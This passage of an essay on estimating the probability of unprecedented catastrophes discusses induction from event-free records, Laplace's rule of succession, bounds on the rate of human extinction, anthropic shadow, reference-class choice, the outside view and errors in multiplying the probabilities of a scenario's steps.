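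The killer strangelet would struggle to meet the first condition, a confident lower bound on the probability, because Kent stressed in his earlier paper that all the evidence was consistent with a probability of zero. Yet he thought the collider's operators should have done more. These positions are consistent if the burden of proof depends on who is asking for what. Someone who wants money to guard against a hypothetical danger should give a reason to think that its probability is at least a certain size, while people who propose to expose everyone else to the danger, as the laboratory at Brookhaven did, should show that it is at most a certain size.

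## What it shows that nothing like this has happened before

People who argue that a disaster is very improbable often begin by pointing out that it has never happened. Philosophers disagreed about what such a record proves long before colliders existed. In *Of Miracles*, David Hume discussed an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony to change his mind, even though the reports were true.

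### Contrary to experience, or outside it

Hume had to explain why the prince could eventually come to believe in ice, when nobody should believe that a dead man had come back to life. He answered that ice was not contrary to the prince's experience, only "not conformable" to it. In a note, he says that the people of Sumatra have always seen water fluid in their own climate, so they should be astonished if their rivers froze. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, and can't be sure what it does there. Putting water somewhere that cold is a new experiment, and its result, he wrote, "is always uncertain".

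A frozen river in Sumatra would be contrary to experience, because every earlier year was a trial of the same thing and no river froze. Those years are strong evidence that Sumatra's rivers won't freeze, but hardly any evidence about rivers in Muscovy, where conditions are outside anything people in Sumatra have experienced. Anyone who argues that a disaster won't happen because it never has is assuming that the past was a trial of the same conditions, and should be ready to defend that assumption.

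Richard Price, a minister who also worked on probability, answered Hume in a dissertation reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price held that knowing what has always happened in certain circumstances gives no reason to expect the same once the circumstances change. He added that people know so little about how nature works that they can seldom tell what even a small change will bring. He thought the king of Siam, who disbelieved in ice in John Locke's earlier version of the story, went wrong by overlooking this. An ordinary man of Price's day would have made the same mistake on hearing that experimenters could store lightning in a bottle and discharge it through people.

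Earman finds the distinction hard to apply. No two situations are alike in every respect, and all reasoning from experience moves from observed cases to unobserved ones. If any difference disqualified a record, no record would be useful. Finding out which differences matter is part of the inquiry. He points out that the prince had some reason to suspect that cold might affect water, since molten metal hardens as it cools and water vapour condenses.

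That test seems workable for disasters too. A new condition makes the past record weaker evidence to the extent that there is reason to think the condition affects the outcome. A new calendar year gives no such reason, but the invention of a bomb that can destroy a city does. Even then, the new condition only makes the record less reassuring. It is not itself evidence that a disaster will happen, just as the prince's ignorance of cold countries was not evidence that their rivers froze.

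Hume's critics also thought he trusted uniform experience too much even when conditions stay the same. He wrote that a wise man treats such experience as "a full proof" of what will happen. Earman reads this as a probability of 1, which would violate Cromwell's rule because no later report could then count against it. He contrasts this with physicists, who have observed vast numbers of protons without confirming that one has decayed, and still pay for experiments to look for decay. Peter Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, describes Earman's book as an "abusive and merciless attack". Whatever Hume meant, the physicists' practice is the better model for someone judging a risk.

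### Counting event-free trials

Price could quantify how strong a record was as evidence. He had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death. According to Stigler's *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay, including all the numerical examples, partly to refute Hume on miracles.

The best-known formula from this work is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, whatever happened in the other trials, and every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely before the first trial. Then, after n trials without the event, the probability that the next trial will produce it is 1/(n + 2).

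If the event has probability p in each trial, the probability of n event-free trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 event-free trials is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the probability that the next trial is event-free given that the first n were. The probability that the event occurs in the next trial is therefore 1/(n + 2).

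The Jeffreys version, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives extra prior weight to values of p close to 0 and 1, and estimates p as 0.5/(n + 1). The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the risk instead of an estimate. This bound is the value of p at which n event-free trials would have had only a 5% probability, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

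Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes 81 event-free years by 2026. Treating each year as a trial gives these figures:

| Formula | Result after 81 event-free years | Event-free years needed to reach one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% a year | about 1 billion |
| Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% a year | about 500 million |
| Rule of three, 3/n | at most 3.7% a year | about 3 billion |

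The two estimates differ by a factor of two only because they start from different assumptions about p. Neither is close to one in a million. A record alone can't support a probability of one in a billion unless it covers roughly a billion comparable trials.

If the chance of nuclear use had been 10% a year, the probability of going 81 years without it would have been about one in 5,000, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. At one in a thousand a year, the probability would have been about 92%, and at one in a billion, almost 100%. The likelihood ratio between these two lower rates is less than 1.1, so someone who is confident that the true rate is one in a billion and not one in a thousand can have drawn almost none of that confidence from the record.

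The rule also covers longer periods. After n event-free trials, the probability that the next r will all be event-free is (n + 1)/(n + r + 1), so after 81 event-free years, the chance of 82 more is only 50%. Price calculated that if a solid with an unknown number of faces had landed on the same face a million times in a row, it would probably land on a different face at least once in the next 1.6 million throws.

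Price concluded that no amount of uniform experience makes it even probable that an exception will never occur. Earman shows that this follows from the starting assumption that every value of p is equally likely. Under that assumption, p = 0 is one point among infinitely many and has probability zero. Someone who starts there is already certain that the event can happen, and no number of event-free trials can change that. Assigning zero probability to a disaster is the same kind of mistake, because it rules out in advance that the disaster can happen.

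An event-free record matters most for disasters that may have no working mechanism. Suppose someone gives even odds to a disaster's being impossible and otherwise treats every per-trial probability as equally likely. After 81 event-free trials, the odds that it is impossible are 82 to 1, and the probability of disaster on the next trial is 1/83 times 1/83, or about one in 6,900. About 32,000 event-free trials would bring it down to one in a billion. The record contributes less to these figures than it seems to, because they also depend on the initial 50%, which needs separate support, such as physical theory. Starting with a 50% chance of impossibility would be indefensible for the use of nuclear weapons, since two have already been dropped on cities.

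### When conditions change, or nobody has tried

All these calculations assume that the chance is the same in every trial. If the prince was 40, he had seen about 14,600 days without ice. Laplace's rule would have given him a probability of about one in 14,600 for ice the next day, and the rule of three an upper limit of about one in 4,900. Those figures are sensible for a pond in his garden, but they don't apply to a river in Moscow in January. Another 40 years of watching the pond would have halved both figures but made them no more relevant to Moscow.

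The formulas are no better when nobody has yet run a trial. With n = 0, the rule of three gives no limit, and Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version both give one half, which is just the average of the values of p that each formula starts with. Nobody thought that a new collider had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth on its first run. The same reasoning would assign one half each to destruction by a black hole, by a strangelet and by some third process, which adds up to 150% even though only one of them could destroy the Earth.

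The fact that a new machine has never caused a catastrophe is not evidence that it is safe, because no machine, safe or unsafe, has caused one before its first use. A track record can help only if it comes from trials of something comparable enough to substitute for the trials the new machine has not had.

### The survival of the human species

Humanity's survival is the longest record directly relevant to human extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to bound the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The paper calculates the rates at which humanity's survival would have been ten times and a million times less probable than at a very low rate of one in 100 million a year.

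| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual bound at 1/10 relative likelihood | Annual bound at 1/1,000,000 relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The method is close to the rule of three, which would give an upper bound of one in 67,000 a year for the shortest record. The bounds are weak for such long records. Even by the more lenient standard, two million years of survival fall just short of establishing a risk below one in a million a year.

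The true natural risk is probably lower than the bounds, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked against other evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species per year. Species in the human lineage lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million. Volcanic eruptions are the hardest to reconcile with the bounds. By a recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, a rate slightly below the one-in-14,000 bound but above every other bound in the table. But such eruptions don't necessarily threaten extinction. The largest of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa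 thrived before and after it.

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so almost all of the 200,000-year record comes from Price's unaltered circumstances. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that at those odds, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound. Kennedy's figure also casts doubt on the 81-year count above, which treats 1962 like any other quiet year. If he was even roughly right, the risk varies so much from year to year that an average is a poor forecast for a crisis year.

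The bound is still useful for risks that are partly natural. A new disease might arise as diseases always have and then spread much further by air travel. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from such a disease at one in a thousand a year implies that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the two-million-year record is the right one. The two sides can then debate whether an increase that large is plausible.

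### Whether survivors can rely on their own record

A further worry about counting years of survival is that nobody would be here to count them if humanity had died out. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that it makes the nearly four billion years that life on Earth has lasted less reassuring. Even if something sterilised the average region of the universe every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in one of the rare regions it had missed.

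They looked for evidence that would be different if catastrophes were common. Some of it comes from objects whose destruction would not have harmed the Earth. If a black hole had swallowed another planet, the planet's mass would still be pulling on its neighbours, so astronomers can tell that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has been swallowed in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have also survived for more than ten billion years.

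This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space rarely lasted long, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed.

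To calculate this, they took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until t if catastrophes happen every τ years on average. They didn't need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay lowers the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. From this they worked out what share of observers would live on planets that formed as late as the Earth or later. The share is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They concluded that catastrophes of this kind happen no more often than about once in a billion years.

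Adrian Kent objected, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that most of the dangers on their list, such as asteroid impacts, threaten a planet only once it has formed. Early and late planets then have the same chance of lasting until observers evolve, so the formation date carries no information about the risk. The factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if the catastrophe would also have prevented the planet from forming, as vacuum decay would. The longer version of their paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes, relies on the formation date only for scenarios that evidence from planets and stars can't rule out.

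Tegmark and Bostrom then derived a bound of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators, arguing that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten. Having previously drawn a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ from radiation policy, he also denied that 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small". The method covers only disasters that nature could cause by itself, so it excludes engineered diseases and nuclear war.

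### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. Imagine a thousand planets like the Earth, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a million years, and suppose that intelligent life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and observers survive on 50 of them. Observers also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 planets with observers have one in their past. The observers would see a frequency of 9% when the true chance was 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

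The factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that are certain to extinguish humanity. They call the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow. They give a possible example from the record of impact craters, which has none that are both very large and recent. If an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater.

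In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference. He accepts that, given our survival, the true rate is likely to be higher than the observed one. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concluded that using history naively was probably fine, though its author worried about having missed something.

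We can check the cancellation with the same eruptions. Suppose the chance of an eruption in a million years is either 50% or 5%, and the rocks show none. Among survivors, a clean record has a probability of about 91% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower, so the shadow leaves a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the lower rate. But the probability of surviving at all was 55% at the higher rate and 95.5% at the lower, which gives another ratio of about 1.7. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.9. An astronomer watching safely from Mars would get the same figure by dividing the 95% chance of no eruption at the lower rate by the 50% chance at the higher rate.

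Thomas makes the general argument with an example. Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times to see how often it lands heads. His dog has a known chance of barking at each head, but it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he can learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. In this analogy, heads are eruptions and a bark is extinction.

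Those who believe in the shadow can reply that a bark wouldn't have removed Jacob. They can compare humanity to someone whose fishing net has six-inch holes, so that it catches only big fish and teaches them nothing about small ones. Thomas answers that the comparison depends on why the net has big holes. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

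His argument is more convincing. If the Martian astronomer and the people on Earth shared everything they knew about volcanoes, it would be odd if they still had to disagree about them. The figure of 5.5 correctly describes what people on surviving planets would find on average if the true chance were 50%, but it doesn't follow that people who don't know the true chance should multiply their estimate by 5.5. The disagreement is mainly about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed the alternative. Someone who thinks they may not will still conclude that there is an anthropic shadow.

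The bound on natural extinction needs little correction for the fact that only survivors can look back. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the possibility that humans had to survive for a long time before they could study their own past. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that became observers would have done so quickly and would look back on about 1,000 years of history, rather than the 200,000 that humans have.

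The bound fails only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, because signs of modern behaviour such as artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. For some hazards, there is also evidence that doesn't depend on humans having survived. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, including those large enough to cause human extinction.

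## Choosing which past cases to compare with

A new experiment has no record of its own, but if no past experiment ended the world, it seems reasonable to expect that this one won't either. The past cases used for comparison form a reference class, and the base rate is how often the event occurred within that class. A new case resembles past cases in many ways, so it belongs to many reference classes, and choosing a different class can lead to a very different estimate.

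### The reference class problem

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn describes John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is considering moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups, so his chance of benefiting is 10% according to the first statistic and 90% according to the second.

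The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English consumptives, if enough of them have moved to Madeira. But narrowing a class leaves fewer members as it makes them more alike, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for a closer match. If the statistics cover only English people in general and consumptives in general, the rule doesn't determine which to use, because neither class contains the other.

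Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as Reichenbach's, which treats probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is a physical tendency of a certain kind of set-up, we have to decide which kind this set-up belongs to. If it is a credence, and a person's credences only have to fit together, the problem doesn't arise, but we have no guidance on what the credence should be. Requiring credences to follow known frequencies brings the problem back. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which facts should constrain a credence.

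Hájek thinks part of the problem is solved if every probability is relative to some condition, as Lindley also held. Smith then has one probability as an Englishman and another as a consumptive, and the two don't conflict. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability should guide Smith when he decides whether to go.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that people who predict many cases at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem of choosing a comparison group, although they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions against what happened to them, but someone assessing a new kind of disaster has only one case and can't wait for the outcome.

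### One experiment in three classes

Suppose a laboratory plans to create a state of matter that, as far as anyone knows, has never existed. A critic warns that it might spread and destroy the Earth. The table puts the experiment into three classes and applies Laplace's rule to each. The sizes of the first two classes are guesses. The size of the third is roughly the number of listed predictions of the end of the world whose dates have passed.

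| Reference class | Members | Probability of disaster | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Experiments that reached conditions found nowhere in nature | 20 | 1 in 22 | 360 million |
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 180 | 1 in 182 | 44 million |

The highest probability is about 450,000 times the lowest. In Venn's example, the classes give different probabilities because English people and consumptives fared differently in Madeira. Here no class contains a disaster, so the probability depends only on the number of members. Adding irrelevant cases to a class will therefore always make the risk look smaller. If every chemistry exercise in every school counts as an experiment, the first class might have 10 billion members, and the probability falls by a factor of a thousand although nothing about the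 new experiment has changed.

This is why novel risks are the worst case for the reference class problem. Only a very broad class has enough members to support a very low probability, and hardly any of those members tested the danger in question. School chemistry exercises, for example, never tested whether a new state of matter would spread. The class of experiments in unnatural conditions is more relevant but has only twenty members. Its one in 22 isn't a sign of serious danger, because it comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, which so few trials do little to change. Narrowing the class further, to experiments that created this particular state of matter, would leave it with no members.

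The third class contains no experiments, and the laboratory's plan belongs to it only because a critic spoke up.

### Past predictions of doomsday

Even so, many people start with that third class, arguing that every prediction of doomsday has failed, so the latest one will too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument. It reviews a century of popular fears about technology, including air war, radioactive fallout, overpopulation and metals running out, and notes that civilisation is still here. It accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs to be evaluated separately, but suggests that so many similar fears must have some common cause besides their plausibility.

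A simple count of the failed predictions offers limited reassurance, since one in 182 is more than 5,000 times as high as one in a million. Even 180 overstates the number of separate trials, because some people made several predictions. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, announced six dates between 1994 and 2011. Most of the predictions also came from religious prophecy, so their failure is weak evidence against an argument from physics.

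The way people collect the cases is a bigger problem. In discussing survivorship, Thomas imagines a man, David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. David learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he went looking for people who had lived to 100. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. Someone who collects famous failed predictions is choosing cases by how they turned out, as David did. A fair test would record warnings as people made them, then wait to see which came true.

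A fair record of warnings about disasters that kill many people but not everyone would include some that came true. Astral Codex Ten notes that warnings about overpopulation never claimed that everyone would die, and that some prophecies of mass death have come true, such as those of the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who argues from false alarms therefore has to show that they are more common than dangers people ignored, which, according to the post, probably no one has done. The post applies the same standard to the opposite argument, that experts have wrongly called things impossible before, since they have also rightly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

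Nobody could keep a fair record of predictions that everyone will die, because no one would be left to write down a success. If Thomas is right that survival is evidence, the unbroken run of failures still shows that the prophets' chance of being right was far below one in ten. Had each of the 180 dates carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about one chance in 170 million of surviving them all. But like the years without nuclear war, the run is little help in distinguishing a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Someone who rejects Thomas's view can't use the run even to rule out a 10% risk.

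A record of failed predictions of catastrophe mainly tests the people who made them. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, its owner can reasonably ignore it, but has no reason to think the house is less likely to burn down than one without an alarm. Similarly, if people predict the end of the world equally often whether or not there is a real danger, a prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. A long history of false alarms is therefore a good reason to give the critic's warning little weight, but not to put the risk of the experiment lower than one would have if nobody had issued a warning.

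A prediction can also fail when the hazard is real. An essay in Palladium quotes Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, who told Parliament in the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air attack. In the Second World War, bombers destroyed large parts of many cities, and about 7% of Europe's population died, by the essay's estimate. Baldwin's prediction failed, but concluding from earlier false alarms that bombers were harmless would have been a worse mistake.

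Sometimes a prediction fails because people act on it. Palladium observes that wealthy countries in the 1970s required industry to clean up its waste, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. A warning that leads people to remove a danger looks like a false alarm afterwards, unless someone checks what would have happened without the warning.

### The outside view

Comparing a case with similar past ones has a good reputation because it often works in everyday forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished an "internal approach", which works from the details of the case, from an "external approach", which treats it as one of many similar cases. Forecasters now usually call these the inside view and the outside view.

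Kahneman and Tversky used the distinction to explain why plans overrun. A building is finished on time only if nothing delays it, such as a strike, a late delivery or bad weather. If there are ten possible delays, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of avoiding all of them is only 35%. People who think through the details of a plan tend to underestimate how these risks add up. Someone who asks how long such buildings usually take doesn't have to list the possible delays.

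Kahneman and Tversky's procedure also uses the details of the case. A publisher forecasting a novel's sales first picks a class of similar books and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. After reading the manuscript, the publisher guesses 12,000, then judges how well such guesses predict sales. If the publisher can correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, the procedure gives a score of 0.6, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The publisher then moves the forecast six-tenths of the way from the average to the guess, to 8,800 copies. With a score of zero, the publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book.

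They said in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, but evidence supports the general idea. LessWrong's *Outside View* reports that Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, and finished one day before it. *The outside view*, on Jason Collins's blog, cites Lovallo and colleagues' 2012 study of private equity investments, in which an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

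Research on overconfidence supports the same conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time instead of 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They see similar conditions again and again, and soon learn what followed.

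Someone judging an unprecedented catastrophe has little or no record of similar cases to use. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasts with this problem, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, "essentially unique". They also accepted that their procedure is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. They defended it on the grounds that a forecaster who tries to catch a few exceptional outcomes will wrongly announce many others, which is harmful in most situations. This is a good reason for a publisher not to expect every promising novel to be a bestseller, but a much weaker reason to use the procedure for a disaster that could kill everyone. Missing that one exceptional case would do far more harm than many false alarms.

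One of their suggestions does apply here, which is to change the quantity being forecast when cases seem too different to compare. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated technologies exceed their development budgets might be comparable even if their costs are not. For the laboratory's experiment, we could ask how often physicists have confidently ruled out an effect that then occurred, instead of how often experiments have destroyed the world. The base rate of such mistakes is above zero, and we can use it to judge how far to trust the physicists' assurances.

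### Choosing the class that suits

Choosing a reference class takes judgement, although advocates of the outside view sometimes present it as a way to keep personal judgement out of a forecast. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View* describes Yudkowsky's complaint that the method leads to "reference class tennis". One person forecasts the effects of the Internet from the invention of agriculture, and another from television. Each thinks the right class is obvious, and neither can prove the other wrong by taking the outside view. Yudkowsky adds that in the experiments supporting the method, the new cases closely resembled the old ones. The Internet is much less like agriculture than this year's Christmas shopping is like last year's.

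His criticism looks right for novel risks, where a skilful arguer can change the answer by several orders of magnitude by choosing a different class of past cases. The laboratory's supporters will compare its plan with all experiments, the critic will compare it with those that reached unnatural conditions, and both can truthfully say that their class contains no disasters.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Daniel Kahneman advised using more than one reference class. If the classes roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, but the forecaster needs to think more if they disagree, as they clearly do when their estimates differ by a factor of 450,000.

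Averaging the three answers does not remove the need to choose which past cases to compare with. Their ordinary average is 1.7%, which comes almost entirely from the highest figure. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. The data provide no reason to prefer either average, and adding a fourth class of cases would change both.

Weighting the classes by causal similarity is better, because it makes people say why a class is relevant. In Venn's example, a doctor who knew that Madeira's climate helped by easing damaged lungs would give most weight to the figures for consumptives and little to those for English people. In the laboratory's case, predictions of the end of the world have no causal connection with the behaviour of matter, so they can be given zero weight. Suppose someone is 98% sure that the new conditions make no difference,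 and so gives 98% of the weight to the class of all experiments and 2% to the class of unnatural conditions. The combined probability is about one in 1,100, almost all of it from the 2%. To bring it down to one in a million, they would have to reduce that 2% to about one in 50,000. Only an argument about how matter behaves, not a count of experiments, could justify so much confidence that the new conditions are harmless.

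Another response is to give a range. Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes cases where a person must adopt a base rate as their credence from cases where they merely may, and allows that a credence may have no precise value. For the laboratory, the range would be from one in 10 million to one in 22. This is too wide to serve as an estimate, but it can still inform a decision. Even the lower end means 800 expected deaths, far above the ten or so that Kent guessed most people would accept from a collider, so these reference classes can't justify the experiment by themselves.

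### Checking a figure from a reference class

A person who bases a probability on past cases should define the class of cases before calculating it. Someone who first sees that 20 experiments give a probability of one in 22 will be tempted to count every repetition of each experiment as a separate trial. That may be the right way to count, but the reason for it should not depend on the result.

Whoever makes the estimate should also give the probability they would get using the class of past cases that an informed opponent would choose. If both probabilities fall on the same side of the acceptable limit, the estimator and the opponent don't need to settle which class is right. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on the choice of class, and readers should know that.

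Anyone estimating the risk from past cases should also say which causal feature those cases share with the new one. All experiments are carried out on purpose, but that has no obvious bearing on whether a new form of matter would spread. The ideal reference class shares the feature that might cause the disaster and has many members. Laboratory experiments rarely provide such a class, but natural events sometimes do. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, and those collisions are a good reference class for a collider's if they match them in the respects that could make a collision dangerous.

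## Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Someone who can't find a good reference class for a disaster can still break it into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. Suppose a laboratory stores a virus that could start a pandemic. The virus gets out only if a container leaks, an air filter fails, an alarm stays silent, a backup seal gives way, and the staff miss the signs. If each of these has a 10% chance in a given year, multiplying them gives one in 100,000. A sixth step at 10% would lower the result to one in a million.

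Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is the most common way to reach a tiny probability without data. It needs no record of past escapes, and the product of a handful of unremarkable guesses is a very small number.

### When the multiplication is valid

For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The alarm's probability has to be the chance that it stays silent after the container has leaked and the filter has failed. Its ordinary failure rate can be used only if the alarm is equally likely to fail whether or not those earlier failures have happened.

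The list also has to cover every route to the disaster. The virus might leave the building inside an infected technician while every safeguard is working. If that has a probability of one in 1,000, the total risk is about 100 times the figure for the listed route. Even a correct product for one route is only a minimum for the probability of the disaster, although people usually present it as a maximum.

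A single step can also happen in more than one way. If each of the five steps had a second, independent way of happening, also with a 10% probability, each step's probability would be 19%, and the product would rise to about one in 4,000.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the laboratory's owners have quietly stopped paying for maintenance. If they have, each safeguard fails with probability 80%, and if they haven't, each fails with probability 9.3%. An inspector who studied any one safeguard would still put its chance of failure at about 10%. But the probability that all five fail is

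0.01 × 0.8⁵ + 0.99 × 0.093⁵ ≈ 0.0033

This is about 0.33%, or about 330 times the one in 100,000 you get by multiplying the separate figures. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the case in which maintenance has stopped.

The error shows up in the conditional probabilities. Each failure makes it more likely that maintenance has stopped, and so makes the next failure more likely:

| Failure | Chance that maintenance has stopped, given the earlier failures | Chance of this failure, given the earlier failures |
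|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% |
| Second | 8% | 15% |
| Third | 43% | 40% |
| Fourth | 87% | 70% |
| Fifth | 98% | 79% |

Adding safeguards widens the gap. With ten, simple multiplication gives one in 10 billion, but the true figure is about one in 930, because each extra safeguard reduces the risk by only a fifth if nobody is maintaining it. Even with five, the simple product is right to within a factor of two only if the chance that maintenance has stopped is below about one in 33,000. Anyone who multiplies five separate figures of 10% is therefore assuming, usually without noticing, that a common cause of failure is very unlikely.

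Dependence can also make a scenario less probable than the product of its steps' probabilities. A virus that kills people within hours has little time to spread, so a scenario that needs both rapid death and wide spread is less likely than multiplying the two probabilities would imply. If we know only that each of five steps has a probability of 10%, the probability of all five could be anything from zero to 10%.

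The upper end of that range is useful because a sequence can't be more probable than its least probable step, however the steps are related. A killer strangelet, for example, could destroy the Earth only if five conditions all held, so a strong enough case against any one of them would make the other four irrelevant.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two was 25%, while prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74%.

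Yudkowsky made this forecast his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a small number. He thinks Silver probably estimated the later stages by picturing Trump as he stood in August 2015, when Silver should have pictured a candidate who had already survived four stages. Yudkowsky adds that the rule is hard to follow even for people who know it, because an imagined surprise changes their minds much less than a real one. They also tend to forget that a stage can come about in more than one way.

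Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so multiplying enough steps will make almost anything look improbable. Someone who gives each of 20 steps a probability of 70% gets about one in 1,250 for the whole scenario. If the right figure for each step was 95%, the answer should have been about 36%. He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, because 95% sounds arrogant to them.

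One election can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. A later wiki article, *multiple stage fallacy*, concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, and puts more weight on the 25% that Silver's method implied after four stages. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver decided that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Fairly small errors would account for the difference, because raising each stage from 50% to 70% takes the product from under 2% to about 12%.

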